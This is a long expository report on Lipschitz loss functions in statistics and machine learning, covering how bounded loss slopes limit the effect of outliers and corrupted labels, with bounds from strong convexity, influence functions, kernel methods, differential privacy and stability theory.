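# Lipschitz loss functions and robustness to outliers and corrupted labels

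## What the slope of a loss function measures

A loss function scores a prediction against an observed value, giving higher scores to worse predictions. Much of statistics and machine learning fits models by minimizing the average score over a set of examples. A loss function is Lipschitz if its slope is never steeper than some fixed number L. Logistic regression, support vector machines, quantile regression and Huber's robust regression all use Lipschitz losses, but least squares does not. The difference matters when some of the recorded values are wrong, because the slope of the loss measures how strongly each example pulls on the fitted model.

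The numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 can be summarised by a single number c, such as the mean or the median, which are both 3. If a clerk misplaces the decimal point and enters 5 as 500, the mean jumps to 102, far from all five entries, while the median stays at 3. *Non-Quadratic Losses*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Lall and Boyd, names this error as a source of outliers, which are data points far from the rest.

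As the lecture slides *constant predictors* set out, the mean minimises the total squared loss (y − c)², and the median minimises the total absolute loss |y − c|. At the minimum, the slopes of the five losses must cancel. The squared loss has a slope of size 2|y − c|, so at c = 3 the entries 1 and 2 pull c down with forces 4 and 2, and the entries 4 and 5 pull it up with forces 2 and 4. Changing the 5 to 500 raises its pull at c = 3 to 994. The forces then balance only at c = 102, where the 500 pulls up with force 796 and the four correct entries together pull down with force 796.

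The absolute loss has a slope of magnitude 1 on either side of the data point, at any distance. At c = 3, two entries pull down and two pull up, each with force 1, and changing the 5 to 500 does not change its pull. A corrupted entry can still move the median, though. If the clerk had entered −500 instead, the pull would have changed direction and the median would have fallen to 2, while the mean would have fallen to −98.

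### Predictions, losses and fitted models

The same approach works for models with inputs. Each example pairs an input x, such as a patient's measurements, with a label y, the value to predict. A model f maps x to a real-valued prediction f(x). In regression, y is a real number and the residual is r = y − f(x). In binary classification, y is +1 or −1, and the sign of f(x) gives the predicted class. The useful quantity is then the margin m = y f(x), which is positive when the predicted class is correct and far below zero, say −10, when the prediction is a confident mistake.

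Rosasco, De Vito and colleagues (2003), in *Are Loss Functions All the Same?*, point out that a loss depends on only one variable, the residual r in regression or the margin m in classification. (They give the residual the opposite sign, as do Lall and Boyd.) Changing the prediction by one unit moves r or m by one unit, up or down, so the loss's slope with respect to the prediction has the same size as its slope with respect to r or m.

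The empirical risk is the average loss over the training data, and empirical risk minimisation means choosing the model that minimises it. Practitioners often add a penalty on the size of the model, weighted by a number λ, to stop it from fitting noise. This report uses "empirical risk minimisation" for both versions. The aim is a low expected loss on new, clean data. The target predictor, f*, is the model with the lowest expected loss on clean data within the class under consideration, such as all linear functions. Many papers call it the oracle. The excess risk of a model is its expected loss on clean data minus that of f*. Bach (2025), in *Learning Theory from First Principles*, instead measures excess risk against the best possible predictor of any kind, which also counts the extra loss from choosing too narrow a class.

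The natural loss for classification is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Minimising it is very often computationally intractable (Alquier, Cottet and Lecué, 2017, *Estimation bounds and sharp oracle inequalities of regularized procedures*), so in practice people minimise a convex function of the margin instead. The logistic and hinge losses are the two most familiar substitutes.

### The slopes of the common losses

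The Lipschitz constant L of a loss is its steepest slope with respect to the prediction, over all predictions and labels. At a corner, the steeper side counts.

The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), with the natural logarithm, and its derivative in m is −1/(1 + e^m). The size of the slope is 0.5 at m = 0, 0.007 at m = 5, where the model is confidently right, and 0.993 at m = −5, where it is confidently wrong. The size approaches 1 as m decreases but never reaches it, so the Lipschitz constant L is 1.

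The hinge loss, which support vector machines use, is max(0, 1 − m). It is flat for margins above 1 and has slope −1 below that, so again L = 1.

Papers define the quantile loss differently. Here it is ρ(r) = r(τ − 1{r < 0}), where τ lies between 0 and 1, r = y − f(x), and 1{r < 0} equals 1 when r is negative and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.9, a prediction one unit too low has a loss of 0.9 and a prediction one unit too high has a loss of 0.1, so the best constant prediction is the 90th percentile of the data. The two slopes have sizes τ and 1 − τ, so L = max(τ, 1 − τ), as in *Error bounds for sparse classifiers in high-dimensions* (Dedieu, 2019). Papers often round L up to 1, which is still a valid upper bound but doubles the constant at τ = 1/2. *Robust Statistical learning with Lipschitz and convex loss functions* (Chinot, Lecué and Lerasle, 2019) uses L = 1 and also applies ρ to f(x) − y,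 which swaps the roles of τ and 1 − τ.

The Huber loss with threshold δ equals r²/2 when the residual r satisfies |r| ≤ δ, and δ|r| − δ²/2 when |r| is larger. The quadratic and linear pieces meet with the same value and slope. Residuals within the threshold pull on the fit in proportion to their size, as in least squares, while every residual past it pulls with force δ, so the loss has Lipschitz constant L = δ.

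The squared loss r² has no such bound, because its slope 2|r| grows without limit. The slope is also unbounded for two classification losses, the squared hinge and the exponential loss used in boosting, a method that combines many weak classifiers. *Logistic regression and surrogate loss functions* (Cesa-Bianchi, 2026) lists both alongside the hinge. The last column of the table below gives the slope at a bad error, which is a margin of −10 in classification and a residual of 497 in regression, the gap between 3 and the clerk's 500.

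| Loss | Formula | Size of slope in the prediction | L | Slope at a bad error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−m)) | 1/(1 + e^m) | 1 | 0.99995 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | 1 if m < 1, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared hinge | max(0, 1 − m)² | 2(1 − m) if m < 1, otherwise 0 | none | 22 |
| Exponential | e^(−m) | e^(−m) | none | 22,026 |
| Quantile | r(τ − 1{r < 0}) | τ if r > 0, 1 − τ if r < 0 | max(τ, 1 − τ) | 0.9 (τ = 0.9) |
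| Huber | r²/2, then a straight line | size of r, capped at δ | δ | 1 (δ = 1) |
| Squared | r² | twice the size of r | none | 994 |

Some authors use the word Lipschitz more loosely. Any convex loss has a limited slope as long as predictions and labels stay within a limited range, and Rosasco and colleagues count a loss as Lipschitz on those terms. For predictions between −M and M, their constant for the squared loss in classification is 2M + 2, while their constant for the hinge loss is 1 for any M. Bach similarly gives half the squared loss a constant that grows with σ, assuming the noise in the labels never exceeds σ in size. Corrupted labels can break such conditions. A slope limit calculated for labels up to 5 no longer applies once a label of 500 appears, so L here has to hold for every label and every prediction.

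The slope can also shrink for large errors instead of staying at L. Lall and Boyd describe a log Huber penalty, which is r² up to a threshold α and logarithmic beyond it, where its slope shrinks as 2α²/|r|. With α = 1, the slope at a residual of 497 is about 0.004. This penalty is not convex, so the average loss can have several local minima, and a fitting procedure may settle in a bad one.

### An inequality with no label in it

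Suppose two models f and g make different predictions for the same input x. On the way from f(x) to g(x) the loss can rise or fall by at most L per unit, and so

|loss(f(x), y) − loss(g(x), y)| ≤ L |f(x) − g(x)|.

*Robust high dimensional learning for Lipschitz and convex losses* (Chinot, Lecué and Lerasle, 2019) defines a loss as Lipschitz if, for any label y, the losses of two models differ by at most L times the distance between their predictions. This bound does not depend on y, so it limits how much better even an extreme label can make one model look than another.

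We can see the benefit in the clerk's example by comparing the constant predictions c = 3 and c = 102. Under the absolute loss, the entry 500 contributes 497 at c = 3 and 398 at c = 102. The difference of 99 in favour of 102 equals the distance between the two predictions, and it is still 99 if the entry is five million. The four correct entries contribute a total of 4 at c = 3 and 398 at c = 102, a difference of 394 in favour of 3, so no value of the fifth entry can make 102 the better prediction. Under the squared loss, the total for the correct entries is lower at c = 3 by 39,600, but the loss on the entry 500 is lower at c = 102 by 88,605. If that entry were five million, the second difference would be about 990 million.

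Because y does not appear in the inequality, Alquier and colleagues can prove error bounds for these estimators with no assumption on the distribution of the labels, whereas most results for the squared loss need the probability of extreme labels to fall off quickly. The labels may even be so extreme that every model in the class has infinite expected loss. The difference in loss between two models still has a finite expectation, because the inequality bounds it, so f* remains well defined as the model with the lowest expected difference in loss from a fixed reference model.

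The inequality limits how much a bad label can contribute, but whether the clean data outweigh that contribution depends on how fast the expected clean loss rises as a model moves away from f*. Theorems about corrupted data therefore have to compare the curvature of the loss with its slope. A loss with a bounded slope can still have very little curvature. For example, *Learning without Concentration for General Loss Functions* (2014) notes that the guaranteed curvature of the logistic loss shrinks exponentially with the length of the interval of predictions considered.

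### Slope times input

Fitting procedures such as gradient descent respond to the gradient, the direction and rate at which an example's loss changes as the model's parameters change. For a linear model f(x) = w·x, with a weight for each coordinate of the input, the chain rule splits the gradient into two factors:

gradient of the loss in w = (slope of the loss at f(x)) × x.

The first factor has size at most L, so the norm of the gradient is at most L‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the length of the input vector. Cesa-Bianchi calculates the gradient of the logistic loss as the input x multiplied by the label and by a number that tends to 1 as the margin falls. If x = (3, 4), which has length 5, and the margin is −10, the gradient has norm 5 under the hinge loss and slightly less under the logistic loss. The norm is 110 under the squared hinge loss and above 110,000 under the exponential loss. In the example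 of the mean and the median, every input was effectively the number 1, so the slopes alone determined the result.

L bounds only one of the two factors, the slope of the loss. Multiplying the input by a thousand can raise the hinge gradient to 5,000, so a single extreme input can ruin a fit even though the slope is bounded. In a neural network, the second factor is the gradient of f(x) with respect to the weights, which has no fixed size and changes during training. A finite L therefore limits an example's effect on the weights only to a multiple of that gradient's size.

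The Lipschitz constant L of the loss is easy to confuse with the Lipschitz constant of the model as a function of its input, which Luo (2025) studies in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*. The model's constant is the largest value of ‖f(u) − f(v)‖/‖u − v‖ over all pairs of different inputs u and v. For a linear model, it is the length of w. It measures how far a small disturbance of the input can shift a trained model's output, and researchers use it to certify resistance to adversarial attacks. L depends only on the loss and is fixed before training begins. The constant prediction 102 has Lipschitz constant zero as a function of its input, so changing a test input cannot affect it, even though one bad training label has ruined it.

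### L depends on units

Halving a loss function also halves its Lipschitz constant L, but the same model still has the lowest average loss, so the fit is no more robust than before. If the objective includes a penalty, the fit does change unless the penalty weight λ is halved too. Comparing Lipschitz constants across papers is therefore not very informative unless the losses are on the same scale.

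Papers scale the same loss differently, which changes its Lipschitz constant, so comparing constants across papers can mislead. Rosasco and colleagues divide the logistic loss by ln 2 so that it equals 1 at a margin of zero, like their other classification losses, and its constant becomes 1/ln 2, about 1.44. The *Lecture Notes* (2019) on robust statistical learning theory give the same figure. Cesa-Bianchi also uses base-2 logarithms but absorbs the factor into the learning rate, the step size of gradient descent. Lall and Boyd write the Huber loss without the factor of one half, so its largest slope is twice the threshold. Alquier and colleagues avoid the issue by rescaling every loss so that its Lipschitz constant L is 1.

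The units of the labels also matter, because the Huber threshold δ is measured in the same units. If y changes from metres to centimetres, δ must be multiplied by 100. A threshold far above the ordinary noise no longer protects against outliers, even though the loss is still Lipschitz. For the entries 1, 2, 3, 4 and 500, the Huber estimate is 3 with δ = 1, 5 with δ = 10 and 27.5 with δ = 100. From δ = 398 upwards it is 102, the plain mean. The course notes *Robust estimation and inference* therefore advise a δ on the scale of the noise. They also warn against estimating that scale from least-squares residuals, which outliers distort, and start from a fit with the absolute loss instead.

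### Three kinds of corruption

In label corruption, some labels take arbitrary values while the inputs stay the same, as with the clerk's 500. A corrupted label can be arbitrarily far from the true value in regression, but in binary classification it can only have the wrong sign. An adversary may still choose to flip the labels where this does the most damage. The inequality above suits label corruption best because x is uncorrupted, and therefore so is the distance between f(x) and g(x).

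Under input corruption, some inputs x take arbitrary values. Statisticians call an extreme input a high-leverage point. The inequality still holds, but its bound can be too large to be useful, because two linear models that nearly agree on ordinary inputs can differ greatly at a corrupted one.

Random label flips reverse each binary label independently with the same fixed probability. *Quantile-based Loss Filtering for Outlier-Robust Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) uses much the same model for its experiments with the logistic and hinge losses, reversing a randomly chosen fraction of the labels. This is a special case of label corruption in which no adversary chooses which labels to flip. Each flipped example contributes a limited amount to the average loss, but together the flipped examples remain a constant share of it as the data set grows. Whether they move the minimiser therefore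 depends on the shape of the loss and on the class of models, not only on whether L is finite.

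## How far one corrupted example can move a fitted model

In a linear model, the loss gradient from a mislabeled example has length at most L times the length of its input, where L is the loss function's Lipschitz constant. How far the example moves the fitted parameters also depends on how quickly the opposing gradient from the rest of the training objective grows as the parameters move from their old values. A squared penalty on the size of the parameters makes the opposing gradient grow at a known minimum rate, which gives an explicit upper limit on the movement.

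Take the linear model f(x) = w·x, a convex loss with Lipschitz constant L, and n training examples whose inputs have length at most R. The fitted parameters minimise

average loss + (λ/2)‖w‖².

Suppose we replace one example (x, y) with any other example (x′, y′) whose input also has length at most R. Let F be the objective before the replacement, with minimiser w, and let G be the objective afterwards, with minimiser v. The distance ‖v − w‖ is how far the replacement moves the model.

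### Replacing one example

The penalty makes the objective strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards at least as fast as a fixed parabola in every direction. At a fraction t of the way from w to v, the squared length of the parameters lies below the straight line between its two end values by t(1 − t)‖v − w‖². The average loss is convex, so it never rises above its own straight line. Together these facts give

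F(w + t(v − w)) ≤ (1 − t)F(w) + tF(v) − (λ/2)t(1 − t)‖v − w‖².

The left side is at least F(w), because w minimises F. Subtracting F(w) from both sides, dividing by t and letting t shrink to zero leaves

F(v) − F(w) ≥ (λ/2)‖v − w‖².

So moving the parameters a distance d away from the minimiser raises the objective by at least λd²/2. The same holds for G, whose minimiser is v, and adding the two inequalities gives

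[F(v) − F(w)] + [G(w) − G(v)] ≥ λ‖v − w‖².

On the left, the penalty and the n − 1 shared examples cancel. Only two changes in loss remain, one on the old example and one on the new, each divided by n. The two models' predictions for an input of length R differ by at most R‖v − w‖, so each change in loss is at most LR‖v − w‖. Hence λ‖v − w‖² ≤ 2LR‖v − w‖/n, and dividing by λ‖v − w‖ gives

‖v − w‖ ≤ 2LR/(λn).

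With L = 1, R = 1, λ = 0.1 and n = 1000, replacing one example moves the parameters by at most 0.02, whatever the new example's label.

Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli (2026) prove this bound for the Huber loss in *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy* by comparing gradients at the two minimisers. The argument above compares values of the objective instead, so it also covers the hinge and quantile losses, which have corners. *Beyond Data Splitting* (2026) handles each corner by allowing any slope between the slopes on its two sides, and obtains a bound of the same order, 1/n, for adding an example.

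The bound applies to exact minimisers, but fitting software usually stops slightly short of the minimum. If it stops when the objective is within α of its minimum, strong convexity guarantees that the result is within √(2α/λ) of the true minimiser. With λ = 0.1 and α = 0.00005, that distance is about 0.03, which is larger than the shift one example can cause. *Optimal Rates for Pure ε-Differentially Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Heavy Tails* (2026) starts from the bound for exact minimisers and then uses strong convexity to account for approximate ones.

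### Changing only the label

When the input stays the same, the limit can be smaller. Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate (2009), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, prove a lemma that gives the sharper version: the minimiser moves by at most 1/λ times the steepest gradient of the difference between the two objectives. If only the label changes, this difference is 1/n times

loss(p, y) − loss(p, y′), where p = w·x is the prediction.

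Let K be the steepest slope of this expression in p. The movement is then at most KR/(λn), and K is at most 2L.

For the logistic loss, the difference between the losses before and after flipping a label from +1 to −1 is log(1 + e^(−p)) − log(1 + e^p), which equals −p. Its slope has size 1 at every prediction p, so K = 1, half the general value of 2L. K is smaller here because the sizes of the two losses' slopes add up to 1 at every p, while the general value allows both slopes to have size L at once.

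When p lies between −1 and 1, the hinge loss has slope −1 for the label +1 and slope +1 for the label −1, so the difference between the two losses is −2p. Outside that interval, one of the two losses is flat, and the difference has a slope of size 1. The steepest slope is therefore 2, which gives K = 2. The hinge and logistic losses both have L = 1, but the limit for a flipped label is twice as large for the hinge loss.

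For the quantile loss, a label above the prediction pulls the prediction up with force τ, and a label below it pulls the prediction down with force 1 − τ. Moving a label across the prediction changes the force by τ + (1 − τ) = 1, and moving it further away on the same side changes nothing, so K = 1 for every τ. At τ = 0.9, the general limit would have used 2L = 1.8.

For half the squared error, (p − y)²/2, the difference has the constant slope y′ − y, so the limit is R|y − y′|/(λn), which grows without bound as |y − y′| increases. The Huber loss with threshold δ behaves like half the squared error for small changes of label, but its slope always stays between −δ and δ, so changing the label can change the slope by at most 2δ. Its K is therefore the smaller of |y − y′| and 2δ.

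If k labels change, their contributions to the gradient add up and the limit becomes k times as large. The last column below shows the limit for ten changed labels among n = 1000 examples, with R = 1 and λ = 0.1. For regression, each changed label moves by 100.

| Loss | K | Limit for one changed label | Limit for ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1 | R/(λn) | 0.1 |
| Hinge | 2 | 2R/(λn) | 0.2 |
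| Quantile | 1 | R/(λn) | 0.1 |
| Huber (δ = 1) | size of the label change, capped at 2 | at most 2R/(λn) | 0.2 |
| Half the squared error | size of the label change | K × R/(λn) | 10 |

If the regression labels moved by 10,000 instead of 100, only the last entry would change, rising to 1,000. With R = 1, each entry is also an upper bound on the change in any prediction, so after ten flips in logistic regression, the predicted class can change only for inputs whose prediction was within 0.1 of zero. For comparison, the logistic parameter vector in this setting never has length above 3.72, because a longer vector would incur a penalty greater than log 2, the average loss of the model that predicts zero everywhere.

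### What depends on the penalty

These limits include the curvature of the penalty but not the curvature from the data, so they can be much larger than the actual shift. Suppose every input equals 1, so that the model is a single constant. Under half the squared error, the penalised fit is the mean of the labels divided by 1 + λ. With λ = 0.1, adding 100 to ten of 1000 labels shifts the mean by 1 and the fit by about 0.91, while the limit is 10. The shift still grows in proportion to the size of the corruption.

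Without the penalty, a bounded slope doesn't limit how far one example can move the fit. Suppose 501 labels equal 1000 and 500 equal 0. Minimizing the absolute loss gives their median, 1000. If one label changes from 1000 to 0, the median falls to 0. The changed label's loss is no steeper than before, but the other 1000 labels are split evenly between 0 and 1000, so the slopes of their losses cancel at every value in between. This is consistent with the formula R/(λn), which grows without limit as λ shrinks to zero.

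The derivation does not cover an unpenalised constant term, or offset, although practitioners often penalise only the weights. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, prove a similar bound for support vector machines without an offset, and leave open whether their argument extends to the usual version with one.

A strong penalty makes the fit more stable but less accurate. Suppose all 1000 labels equal 1000, and the model is again a constant c, fitted with the quantile loss at τ = 1/2 and λ = 0.1. For c below 1000, the average loss has slope -1/2 and the penalty has slope 0.1c, so the two cancel at c = 5. The fit is wrong by 995 even though the data are clean. Corrupting one label could hardly move the fit because the slope of the loss is bounded, but that bound also keeps the correct labels from overcoming the penalty.

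### Influence functions

The influence function is an older statistical measure of the effect of a bad observation, and it needs no penalty. It is the rate at which an estimate moves as a tiny fraction of the data shifts to a chosen point. Frank Hampel developed it in work of 1968 and 1974, after Peter Huber introduced M-estimators in 1964. M-estimators minimise a sum of losses over the observations. The M stands for "maximum likelihood-type", because maximum likelihood is a special case.

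Let s(p, y) be the slope of the loss in the prediction p. In a very large clean sample, the parameters w of a linear M-estimator satisfy

E[s(w·X, Y) X] = 0,

where E is the average over the clean distribution. The pulls of all the examples cancel. Now give a fraction ε of the data the fixed value (x, y). The new parameters w(ε) satisfy

(1 − ε) E[s(w(ε)·X, Y) X] + ε s(w(ε)·x, y) x = 0.

Differentiate this equation in ε and set ε = 0. The clean pulls already cancel, so reducing their weight contributes nothing. Two terms remain: H times the rate of change of w, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the expected clean loss, and the pull of the planted point. They must sum to zero, so

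influence function = −H⁻¹ × s(w·x, y) × x.

The influence of a planted example on the fitted model is the product of the inverse curvature of the clean loss, the slope of the loss at the planted point, and the planted input x. The label y enters only through the slope, so a Lipschitz loss, which limits the slope, bounds the influence in y. It does not bound the influence in x, because x is also a separate factor.

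If the clean labels follow a standard normal distribution, half the squared error has curvature 1, so a planted label y has influence y on the mean. The absolute loss has slope ±1, and its expectation has curvature 0.80, twice the density at the median, so a planted label has influence ±1.25 on the median wherever it lies. If one per cent of the labels equal 500, the mean moves by 5 and the median by 0.013.

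The same calculation for a line through the origin shows how influence grows with the size of the input. Suppose the inputs have mean square 1 and the noise is standard normal and independent of them. Under the absolute loss, the influence of a planted point on the line's slope has size 1.25|x|, which is 1.25 at x = 1 and about 1,250 at x = 1000. Under the logistic loss, an extreme input does little harm if the model already classifies it correctly, because the slope of the loss is close to zero there, but it can do great harm if its label is wrong.

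How far a corrupted label moves the fit depends as much on the curvature of the average loss as on the slope of the loss. When the density of clean labels near the median is low, the average absolute loss curves little there, and a corrupted label has a large influence. The 1001 labels split between 0 and 1000 are an extreme case, with no labels between the two values.

The influence function is a derivative at ε = 0, so it is only reliable when the fraction of corrupted labels is small. If a fraction ε of standard normal labels is replaced with very large values, the influence function predicts that the median moves by 1.25ε. At ε = 0.1 the prediction is 0.125 and the true shift is 0.14. At ε = 0.4 the prediction is 0.50 and the true shift is 0.97. At ε = 0.5 the corrupted labels can move the median arbitrarily far, although the influence function is still 1.25.

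### Kernels that limit the input

Giving less weight to examples with extreme inputs can limit the remaining factor, x. Mallows-type estimators multiply each example's influence on the fit by a weight that depends on x. The factor then becomes weight(x) × x, which stays bounded if the weight falls quickly enough as x grows. *Consistency and robustness of kernel-based regression in convex risk minimization* (Christmann and Steinwart, 2007) compares these estimators with kernel methods, where the choice of kernel can also keep this factor bounded.

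A kernel method replaces each input x with a feature vector Φ(x), which may have infinitely many coordinates, and fits a linear model to these vectors. It never computes the vectors themselves, only the kernel k(x, x′), which is the inner product of Φ(x) and Φ(x′). The length of Φ(x) is therefore √k(x, x), which is ‖x‖ for the linear kernel and 1 at every input for the Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²). The derivation from strong convexity still holds with Φ(x) in place of x, so R = 1 for the Gaussian kernel without any restriction on the inputs.

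Christmann and Steinwart prove that the influence function exists for kernel regression when the loss is convex and twice continuously differentiable, the kernel is bounded and continuous, and the labels satisfy a moment condition. Their formula again has the form inverse curvature times slope times input, with Φ(x) as the input. They use the penalty λ‖f‖², without the factor of one half, so it adds a curvature of 2λ in every direction. For the Gaussian kernel, the part of the influence that depends on the planted point therefore has size at most L/(2λ). For losses that depend only on the residual, with this kernel and unrestricted labels, they conclude that the influence function is bounded if and only if the loss is Lipschitz. It is therefore bounded for the logistic loss for regression but not for least squares.

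They also prove a bound that does not depend on derivatives and holds for any contaminated fraction ε. In the notation used here, with the penalty (λ/2)‖f‖², the fitted function moves by at most 4LRε/λ. The strong convexity argument already used for one example halves this to 2LRε/λ. For L = R = 1 and λ = 0.1, the smaller bound is 0.2 when 1% of the data is arbitrarily contaminated and 6 when 30% is, which is too large to be of much use.

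In an illustration from the same paper, Christmann and Steinwart fit two kernel models to 101 points, with x from −5 to 5 in steps of 0.1 and y equal to x plus standard normal noise. One model uses least squares and the other uses the ε-insensitive loss, which is zero for residuals below a tolerance (here 0.1) and has slope 1 beyond it. The two curves nearly coincide on clean data. When one point moves to (−2, 100), the least-squares curve bends towards it much more than the ε-insensitive curve does.

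Christmann and Steinwart then restore the original data and add one, two and three points at (100, 0), all with the ε-insensitive loss. These points strongly affect the fit with a linear kernel, while the Gaussian-kernel predictions remain stable. With their setting γ = 0.1, the Gaussian kernel makes the feature vectors at x = 100 and x = 5 almost exactly orthogonal, so a point added at x = 100 hardly changes the prediction at x = 5. The added points still control the predictions near x = 100, where there are no other data. They conclude that robust predictions are in general impossible in such regions.

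The moment condition on the labels excludes some heavy-tailed contamination, as they point out. If the contaminating distribution's tails are so heavy that the expected loss is infinite, the penalised objective is infinite for every model, even when the contaminated fraction is tiny. For a Lipschitz loss, measuring each model's loss relative to a fixed reference model removes this difficulty, as it did in the definition of f*.

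*On Robustness Properties of Convex Risk Minimization Methods for Pattern Recognition* (Christmann and Steinwart, 2004) had already given conditions for bounded influence in classification, and its cases include kernel logistic regression and support vector machines. The 2007 theorem on the influence function does not cover the quantile, Huber and ε-insensitive losses, which are not twice differentiable everywhere. *Bouligand Derivatives and Robustness of Support Vector Machines for Regression* (Christmann and Van Messem, 2008) extends the result to all three with a one-sided derivative that allows for corners. Its theorem requires a minimum penalty that depends on the curvature of the loss. The minimum is zero for the quantile and ε-insensitive losses, but the Huber loss with a Gaussian kernel requires λ > 1/2 on the paper's scale, a heavy penalty. The bound from strong convexity requires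 no such minimum.

### The same bound in private learning

Differential privacy is a guarantee that a published result reveals little about any one person in the data. An algorithm satisfies it with privacy budget b if replacing one person's record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^b. An algorithm can achieve this by adding enough random noise to the fitted parameters to hide the effect of any single record. The amount of noise needed depends on the sensitivity, the greatest distance that replacing one record can move the parameters. For penalised learning, the sensitivity is at most 2LR/(λn).

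Chaudhuri and colleagues work with L = R = 1 and a penalty that matches (λ/2)‖w‖², which gives a sensitivity of at most 2/(λn). They add a noise vector whose probability density falls exponentially with its length, at rate λnb/2. With n = 1000, λ = 0.1 and b = 1, the rate is 50, and the noise for a ten-parameter model has an average length of 0.2, ten times the sensitivity. Their proof requires a differentiable loss, so, as *Revisiting Differentially Private Regression* (2015) notes, it does not directly apply to support vector machines. Chaudhuri and colleagues replace the hinge loss with smooth approximations.

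Cairney-Leeming and colleagues use the Huber loss and Gaussian noise, under a related definition of privacy with budget ρ. The noise must have variance 2R²δ²/(λ²ρn²). With R = δ = ρ = 1, λ = 0.1 and n = 1000, the noise in each parameter has a standard deviation of 0.014. Doubling δ, the Huber threshold, doubles this standard deviation. For the squared loss with unrestricted labels, no finite amount of this noise is enough, because one record can move the fit arbitrarily far.

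Privacy and robustness both require a limit on how far any single record can move the fitted parameters in the worst case. The sensitivity bound provides that limit for honest and corrupted records alike, but it does not show whether the parameters were good to begin with.

### Stability and test loss

Bousquet and Elisseeff use the effect of one example to study overfitting. They call a learning algorithm uniformly stable with constant β if removing any one example, from any training set, changes the loss on any possible test example by at most β. For a penalised fit, the constant follows from the earlier calculation. Removing an example leaves only one of the two loss terms in the derivation, so the parameters move by at most LR/(λn). A prediction then moves by at most LR²/(λn), and the loss on a test example by at most

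β = L²R²/(λn).

The Lipschitz constant appears twice because it limits both how far one training example can move the fitted model and how much that movement can change the test loss. For the hinge loss with R = 1, λ = 0.1 and n = 1000, β is 0.01.

Stability limits overfitting because a training example differs from a fresh one from the same source only in that the model was fitted to it. Swapping the two in the training set and refitting changes the loss on either by at most 2β, so on average the test loss exceeds the training loss by at most 2β, or 0.02 here.

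A guarantee for one particular training set is much weaker. Bousquet and Elisseeff show that, with probability at least 1 − q, the test loss exceeds the training loss by at most

2β + (4nβ + M)√(ln(1/q)/(2n)),

where M is an upper limit on the loss. Their version for support vector machines bounds the rate of misclassification, using a training loss capped at 1, so M = 1. With q = 0.05 and the numbers above, the allowance is about 1.6, which is useless for an error rate that cannot exceed 1. With λ still at 0.1, it would take about 250,000 examples to bring it down to 0.1.

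Least squares can be stable in this sense too, but only when the labels have a known range. For labels between 0 and B, the constant that Bousquet and Elisseeff obtain is proportional to B². Raising the top of the range from 5 to 500, as the misplaced decimal point did, makes the constant 10,000 times larger. Counting classification mistakes directly does not give this stability, because a tiny change in the model can make a correct classification wrong. Their results for classification therefore rely on a loss that changes gradually with the prediction.

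Bousquet and Elisseeff observe that a stable algorithm must make a significant number of errors on its training data, because an algorithm that only minimises training error follows individual examples too closely. These errors can help when some labels are wrong, since fitting every label would mean fitting the wrong ones.

The theorem assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution. If the labeling process gets a tenth of the training labels wrong, the bound compares the training loss with the loss on new labels that have the same error rate. The loss on clean data could be quite different. Even with clean labels, a small gap does not imply a good model. The constant fit of 5 to labels that all equal 1000 has a gap of zero, because its loss is 497.5 on both the training data and any new example.

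## What theorems guarantee when a fraction of labels is corrupted

The bounds so far limit how far corrupted examples can move a fitted model. They do not limit how far the model ends up from f*, the target predictor on clean data. Finite-sample theorems do, for a training set of a given size N. They measure the distance between two models f and g by the root-mean-square gap between their predictions on a new clean input X:

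‖f − g‖ = √(E[(f(X) − g(X))²]).

For two constant predictions, this is the difference between them. For two linear models whose inputs have independent Gaussian coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1, it is the length of the difference between their weight vectors.

### Labels with any distribution

Alquier and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for penalised fits, where the penalty is λ times any norm of the model. They assume that the examples are independent draws from one distribution, that the class of models is convex (it contains every weighted average of its members), and that the predictions are either bounded or light-tailed. They assume nothing about the distribution of the labels or how the labels depend on the inputs. If the expected loss also rises fast enough around f*, in a sense made precise below, then with high probability

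excess risk ≤ C × W × ρ/√N.

Here C is a constant, W measures the complexity of the set of models with norm at most 1, and ρ can be 20 times the norm of f*. With that ρ, quadrupling the data halves the bound. A much smaller ρ works when the penalty is the sum of the absolute weights and only s of the p weights in f* are nonzero. For logistic regression with standard Gaussian inputs, ρ is then of order s√(log p/N), and the excess risk is of order s log p/N. The recommended λ is a multiple of W/√N, so it can be chosen without knowing how noisy the labels are.

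The theorem covers labels with extremely heavy tails, but it has no separate term for corruption. Corrupted labels are part of the single distribution that generates the data, and f* is the best model for that distribution. In the earlier example, where very large values replace a tenth of the standard normal labels, the theorem describes how quickly the median approaches 0.14 as N grows, but not how far 0.14 is from the clean median of 0.

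### The contraction principle

The contraction principle removes the labels from the bound. A fitted model minimizes the average loss on the training data, so it can be far from f* only if some distant model has an average loss at least as low as that of f*. To rule this out, we need to bound how far the average loss can differ from the expected loss by chance, for all models at once.

Let D_i(f) = loss(f(X_i), Y_i) − loss(f*(X_i), Y_i) be the difference in loss between f and f* on example i. A standard argument, called symmetrisation, attaches an independent random sign σ_i = ±1 to each example. The largest gap between the sample average of D_i(f) and its expectation is then, on average, at most twice the average of

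max over f of |σ_1 D_1(f) + … + σ_N D_N(f)|/N.

This quantity is large if, for most random sign patterns, some model's differences in loss match the signs. It still depends on the labels, but the contraction principle lets us replace each D_i(f) with L(f(X_i) − f*(X_i)), which introduces another factor of 2.

The proof removes one label at a time. Leave out the absolute value, which accounts for the extra factor of 2, and let S(f) be the sum of all the terms except the first. Averaging over the two values of σ_1 gives

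½ max over f of [S(f) + D_1(f)] + ½ max over g of [S(g) − D_1(g)],

which equals half the maximum over f and g together of S(f) + S(g) + D_1(f) − D_1(g). The f* terms in D_1(f) − D_1(g) cancel, leaving the difference between the losses of f and g on the same example. By the Lipschitz inequality, this is at most L|f(X_1) − g(X_1)|. Exchanging f and g does not change S(f) + S(g), so the maximum stays the same if we drop the absolute value. Splitting it into two halves again gives

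½ max over f of [S(f) + L f(X_1)] + ½ max over g of [S(g) − L g(X_1)].

This is the expression we started with, except that L times the prediction has replaced the difference in loss, so the label Y_1 no longer appears. We can subtract f*(X_1) from both predictions because the two subtracted terms cancel. Repeating the step for the other examples removes their labels too.

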